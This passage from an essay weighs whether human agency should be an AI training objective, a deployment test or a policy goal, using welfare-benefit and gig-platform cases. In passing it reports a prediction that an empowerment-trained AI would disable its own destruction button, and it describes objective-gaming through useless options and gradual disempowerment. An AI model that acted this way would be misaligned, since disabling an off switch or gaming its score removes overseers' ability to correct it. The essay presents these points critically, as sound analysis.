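Any approximation also needs a model of how people and the world behave, and errors in that model can inflate the system's score. If a platform's model overestimates how many drivers find the appeal form, the software can record a high score even though most suspended drivers do not know what to do. Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger of "wishful thinking" and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

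### Deciding which goals count

A measure of power that counts goals instead of outcomes can still be distorted by worthless options, because the list of goals may include them. Suppose a courier can achieve every goal on her list, which consists of 60 possible start times and the removal of an unfair rating. Her power is log2 61 = 5.93 bits. If the company abolishes appeals against ratings, she might lose her livelihood, but her power falls by only 0.02 bits. It falls by almost a whole bit if the company instead offers start times every half hour rather than every quarter of an hour, leaving 30, which she might not even notice.

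Whoever writes the list can therefore determine the result by dividing some goals more finely than others. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose. But every arrangement of the seven useless switches would then be a goal too. They also suggest having the AI gradually learn which goals people really have and give those more weight. That would make the score more relevant, but it would bring back the risk Mitelut and colleagues describe, that the system influences the wants it is supposed to serve.

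### Checking people's control in a working system

None of these objectives has an established link to a person's sense of control. The people in the grids are programs that follow a route, so those experiments can't measure it. Researchers could test the link by giving real users assistants with different objectives, then comparing the users' actual success and how much control they report over specific outcomes.

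A platform could also use these ideas to monitor a system without training it on them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to calculate a minimum for what they call *goal revelation*, the amount that outcomes reveal about what people were trying to achieve. The calculation uses two figures from the system's records, how often people achieve their goals and how often they would do so by chance. If couriers each want one of four equally common shifts, they would get the right one by chance 25% of the time. A 90% success rate then means that goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits, and a fall to 60% lowers the minimum to 0.40 bits.

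A system that never gave couriers the shift they wanted would score 0.42 bits, slightly more than one that succeeded 60% of the time, because consistently denying people what they want also reveals what they wanted. The platform would therefore have to check that couriers got their preferred shift more often than they would by chance before treating a high score as a good result. It would also have to ask what each courier wanted and record the answer before the software made its decision, which few automated systems do.

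## Should preserving human agency be an explicit objective?

There is a good case for making human agency an explicit goal of public policy, and for requiring organisations to protect it when they use software to make important decisions about people. The case for training AI systems to maximise agency is weaker. Nobody has a measure of agency reliable enough to optimise, and much of the software that suspends workers or calculates benefits has no training objective at all. AI developers have endorsed human control in general terms, but they mostly promise that people will be able to stop or correct an AI system, which is different from letting someone challenge a decision the system makes about them.

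### Objective, test or policy goal

A developer could make agency a *training objective*, as a score or as part of a written standard for the AI system's behaviour. An organisation could make it a *deployment test* that a system must pass before it makes decisions about people. For example, the test might require that anyone the system suspends can reach a person with the power to reverse the suspension. A government could make agency a *goal of public policy* and pursue it through employment law, benefit levels and competition between platforms, as well as rules about software.

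An argument for one of these proposals may not support the others. Robodebt's software divided annual income by 26, so it had no training objective to improve, but a deployment test might have stopped it. A deployment test does little for a courier who can't leave a platform because there is no other work in town. A rival employer or decent unemployment benefits would help. A government could require that people be able to contest benefit decisions, yet think it reckless to train a powerful AI system to increase "human agency" across a whole society.

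Developers already test their models for some threats to human control. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft checks its most advanced models for the ability to undermine human control to the point where nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut them down. It also checks for the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale. A model with neither ability could still be used to run a benefits system whose decisions people can't appeal.

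### Choosing for oneself

Suppose two people live in identical flats and do the same job for the same pay. One chose the flat and the job. An official assigned the other person theirs, and happened to pick what that person would have chosen. Anyone who thinks the first person's life is better in some way values agency in itself, not only for what it brings. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if it isn't the best in itself.

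The comparison shows only that agency has some value. Most people would give up a good deal of choice to be cured of a serious illness. The value of agency also depends on the choice, since a say in whether you lose your job matters far more than having 60 start times instead of 30. The argument therefore supports protecting people's choices in areas such as work, home and relationships, but not increasing the number of options everywhere.

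The argument is also about agency, not sense of control. If the second person wrongly believed they had chosen the flat, they might be as satisfied as the first, but they would still not have chosen it.

### Correcting errors

People often have information about their own case that a system lacks. Tess, the Universal Credit claimant whose employer misreported her wages, had the payslips that proved it. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims and gets 2% of them wrong. If half of the 2,000 people affected notice the mistake and get it corrected, the number of wrong decisions falls to 1,000 without anyone improving the software. Complaints can also expose a faulty rule, which the agency can then fix for people who never complained.

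Whether this argument holds depends on the facts. Suppose 5,000 people with correct decisions also appeal, and careless reviewers reverse 10% of those decisions. That creates 500 new errors and halves the benefit of the appeals. If the software were wrong in only 0.1% of cases, appeals would correct 50 errors and create 500. The agency might still want appeals, because paying someone slightly too much usually does less harm than wrongly stopping their money. But the more accurate the software becomes, the more the value of appeals depends on good reviewers.

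### Power that nobody can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that dependence on someone else's unchecked power is wrong even when that person is kind. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines *domination* as the capacity to interfere in another person's choices on an arbitrary basis, whether or not anyone uses it. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to take account of the other person's interests and opinions. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and he has to keep the master in a good mood.

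Suppose a ride-hailing platform reserves the right to close any driver's account without giving a reason, but has never done so unfairly. Its drivers might score well on the mastery scale. On Pettit's view, the platform still dominates them, and they have reason to avoid complaining and to accept trips they would rather refuse. The platform would dominate them less if the law required it to give reasons for closing accounts and a tribunal could restore those accounts, even if the drivers' working day stayed the same.

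Critics reply that unused power limits people's freedom only by making interference more likely, so drivers are almost entirely free if the platform will almost certainly never use its power over them. Pettit answers that, by this reasoning, people could make themselves free by flattering whoever has power over them, since flattery makes interference less likely. This answer is persuasive in the drivers' case, because a driver who protects an account by never complaining has lowered the risk of suspension, but it would be odd to call the driver freer as a result.

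Pettit's argument counts against relying on a training objective. A very powerful AI system that had learned to increase people's agency would resemble the kindly master if nobody could correct it. Training might make the system benevolent, but a check on its power would have to come from outside it, such as from courts, regulators or a working off switch. Heitzig and Potham predict that a system with their objective would disable a button that could destroy it, which is troubling because the button is such a check.

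The argument doesn't require everyone to get their way. A motorist who has to pay a parking fine is not necessarily dominated if a court can cancel the fine and voters can change the rules behind it.

### Many small handovers

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could collectively lose influence even if each transfer of power to AI were harmless by itself, without a sudden takeover, a hostile AI system or any single breakthrough. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, each organisation has a reason to use it, and people lose the leverage that came from being needed. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another, since those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture.

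Suppose a delivery company with 1,000 couriers automates 100 of the jobs each year. At first a strike would stop every delivery, but after nine years it would stop only a tenth of them. Each year the company might lower prices and treat the departing couriers generously, so all nine deployments could pass if each were tested separately. The argument therefore supports preserving agency as a goal of public policy more than as a test for each deployment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that managing this risk would largely consist of meeting people's needs and controlling how society adopts AI.

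The argument is a forecast, and it could be wrong at several steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might instead provoke voters into stopping the process, or it might destroy the consumer spending that pays for it. People who lose their jobs still have the vote, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If they are right, resistance will get harder over time, which is a reason to act before the evidence is conclusive.

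### Objections to aiming at agency

One objection is that people often want someone else to decide. A woman might let an assistant choose her energy tariff because she would rather spend her time on other things, and a system that counted this as a loss of agency would be overriding her choice. But she keeps her agency if she knows what she has handed over and can take it back. Taking a decision back can become harder with time, since a shop that has let software set its prices for ten years may no longer employ anyone who knows how to set them. The objection is a good reason not to penalise delegation, but it doesn't apply to most workers and claimants, because the platform or agency delegated the decision without asking them.

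Human discretion can also be arbitrary, and software that applies a published rule can limit the power of a supervisor who favours friends. Anyone who wants to protect workers' agency can accept this limit on the supervisor's. Workers still need a legitimate way to influence the outcome. An effective appeal provides one, but a manager's signature on the software's decision may not.

Protecting agency can also make decisions slower or less accurate, and in some cases lead to deaths. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters of handing decisions to AI use self-driving cars as an example. They argue that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. If human drivers caused ten deaths per billion kilometres and software caused two, letting people drive themselves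 would cause eight more deaths per billion kilometres, and some of the dead would be pedestrians who had no say. Safety should probably take priority over agency here, particularly since passengers would still choose where to go.

Few decisions about workers and claimants involve a trade-off this stark. A platform may need to suspend a driver immediately after a passenger reports an assault, but someone can still review the case within two days. An appeal against a benefit decision doesn't delay the original payment.

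One person's agency can reduce another's. A driver's freedom to refuse any trip may leave a wheelchair user stranded, and in the grid experiments by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, assistants often helped their user but left a bystander worse off. Increasing agency is therefore an incomplete objective until someone decides whose agency counts and how much. Governments face the same problem with income and health, which they promote while arguing about how to distribute them. This is a reason for elected legislatures, rather than the company that trains the assistant, to decide how agency is distributed.

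Any measured target can be gamed. An AI system trained to maximise empowerment might give people useless switches, and an agency required to offer human review might hire one person to approve 200 decisions a day. The problem is worse for a training objective, because training searches through a huge range of behaviour for anything that raises the score. Auditors can catch an agency's tricks by examining a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody challenged. Checking every way a powerful AI system might raise its score would be much harder.

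If the target is people's sense of control, a platform's cheapest way to improve it may be reassurance. It could send suspended drivers a warm message with a "have your say" button and never read what they write. Actual agency is therefore a better target, with surveys of felt control as a check. If drivers feel powerless even though appeals work, the platform probably needs to publicise the appeals process. A regulator should investigate if drivers feel in control but no appeal ever succeeds. There is nothing wrong with truthful reassurance, and feelings still matter in their own right, because a frightened driver suffers even if the fear is mistaken.

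### Developers' written standards

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of how it wants the model to behave. Askell and Carlsmith treat respect for autonomy there as part of being helpful. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. Claude should also encourage users to think independently and avoid fostering reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

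An assistant that behaved this way would not quietly turn a cancellation letter into a suspension, as the scripted assistant in Yang's experiment did. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always follow the document, and its researchers found conversations in which Claude could have distorted users' beliefs or actions.

These protections are mostly for the people who use Claude. If a benefits agency used it to process files, a claimant would be a third party. Claude should care about third parties' wellbeing, and in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Claude is also supposed to follow a business's instructions when there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. It should refuse to cause serious harm, but it might not see a lawful benefits system with a poor appeals process as harmful. Claude could therefore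 respect the autonomy of the official who uses it while helping to run a system that gives claimants very little autonomy.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, meant to guide its model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the code, Microsoft's models would never resist correction or shutdown, and would communicate in ways people can understand. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks, including on whether an AI system should respect a user's boundaries. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would then use the code to train its models (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

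Microsoft insists that its models accept shutdown, and Anthropic ranks human oversight of AI above Claude's other priorities. Human control over an AI system is valuable, but it is not the same as an individual's control over their own life. Officials could have switched off Robodebt at any time, but that did not help the recipients, who had no power over the officials.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, comes closest to adopting agency as an objective. It states that AI "should maximize human empowerment", but its two proposed principles concern AI capability. They would set evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and require developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold. The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text and does not measure what people can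 do. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is harsh, since requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards could delay a release, but evolving limits can always be raised.

### The dispute over handing over decisions

AI leaders argued publicly about human agency in November 2026. Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Mills also quoted past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions, which suggests he thinks agency matters in itself. Meta's Alexandr Wang rejected any "handover" of society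 to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says Amodei did not address his previous remarks, though Castro reports that he pointed to essays and interviews arguing for democratic oversight.

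Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) considers it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

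Some people who expect a handover of control to AI don't want one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who thought that rule by a benevolent AI was unavoidable, and preferable mainly to extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus", and said in a Harvard lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*; Ball published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, 2026). Asking whether a handover is desirable would have little point if it really were inevitable, but companies that could still decide differently can't justify one by predicting it.

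Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful for cars and drugs, but it doesn't fit many automated decisions. Software that calculates a claimant's benefit completes a task for the agency, but it also exercises the state's power over the claimant. It makes more sense to ask whom a decision affects and whether they can refuse or contest it. A passenger in a self-driving car chose the destination and can take the bus tomorrow, while the claimant didn't choose the software's goal and can't switch to an alternative.

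### How many companies acknowledge the risk

Few large companies publicly mention loss of agency as a risk of AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 more drawn at random from the next 900. It looked for statements recognising any of the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository, including "loss of human agency". Software classified the relevant passages, and people checked every classification.

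| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it | Estimated share of the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Lack of transparency | 19% | 7.3% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

The four companies that acknowledged loss of agency were all in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and web search. None of the 100 randomly chosen companies acknowledged it, but the share among the 1,000 largest could still plausibly be as high as 3%. No bank, insurer, retailer or transport company in the sample mentioned it, although many such companies use software to assess customers or manage staff.

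The study measured what companies acknowledge, not what they do. A retailer might give its warehouse staff a real say over scheduling software without ever describing loss of agency as an AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some action against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to link the action to a particular risk. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was listed when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025.

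The companies' silence is also poor evidence that the risk is minor. Across the 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. They suggest asking companies to report on a standard set of AI risks and say which measures address each one. These reports would at least show whether a promise to keep people in control refers to the company's own staff or to the people its software makes decisions about.

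### A test case: accurate benefits without influence

Suppose a government replaces its benefits officials with software that automatically pays people based on their earnings, rent and health records. The officials paid 30,000 of every million claimants the wrong amount, and the software does so for 1,000. But claimants can't explain their circumstances, question the result or appeal.

Someone who cares most about accuracy would keep this system, and even someone who cares about agency should hesitate before rejecting it. Claimants have no influence over the decision, but they no longer spend days on forms, and a reliable income gives them more control over everything else. A man who knows his rent money will arrive can afford to leave an abusive employer. He may have more agency overall than he had when officials decided his claim, even though he has less over the benefit.

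Correcting errors is a strong reason to add an appeal. The 1,000 wrong payments may go to the same people every month, perhaps because their records are unusual, so a woman whose tax file has been mixed up with someone else's could go without money for years. A faulty update could also underpay 200,000 people at once, and without appeals, no complaints would alert anyone. Appeals need not be expensive. If 10,000 people appealed each year and each case cost £100, the total would be £1 million, or £1 per claimant, and everyone else would get their money just as quickly.

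Even with error-free software, Pettit's objection would remain if a minister could secretly change the formula overnight, because claimants would still depend on the minister's goodwill. The objection would be much weaker if parliament set the formula, auditors published the results and courts could enforce the rules. Claimants still couldn't negotiate the formula individually, but they could vote for a party that promised to change it, as people can with the state pension age. Whether the rules are fair, for example whether £400 a month is enough, would also remain a political question.

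Losing the officials could also remove a check on the government. A government that wanted to cut off its opponents' benefits once needed thousands of officials to cooperate, and some would have refused or told a journalist. With the automated system, it might need only a few programmers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of lost leverage, and an individual right of appeal would do little to replace it. Independent access to the system's code and payment records would help more.

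The value of choosing for oneself is a weaker objection to this system, because few people express who they are through how their housing allowance is calculated. The objection would be much stronger if the software also assigned claimants to jobs. Even if it correctly predicted where each claimant would earn the most, it would be making a choice that people have good reason to want to make themselves.

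A deployment test could require the appeal and the monitoring, and public policy could settle who controls the formula. A training objective would add little, because software that applies a fixed formula has nothing to train, and if the agency used a learned model, it would want the model to predict entitlements accurately. Training the model to maximise claimants' agency could even do harm. Money gives people options, so training would reward the model for paying claimants more than the law allows. If it did so, it would take a decision about public spending away from voters and their representatives.
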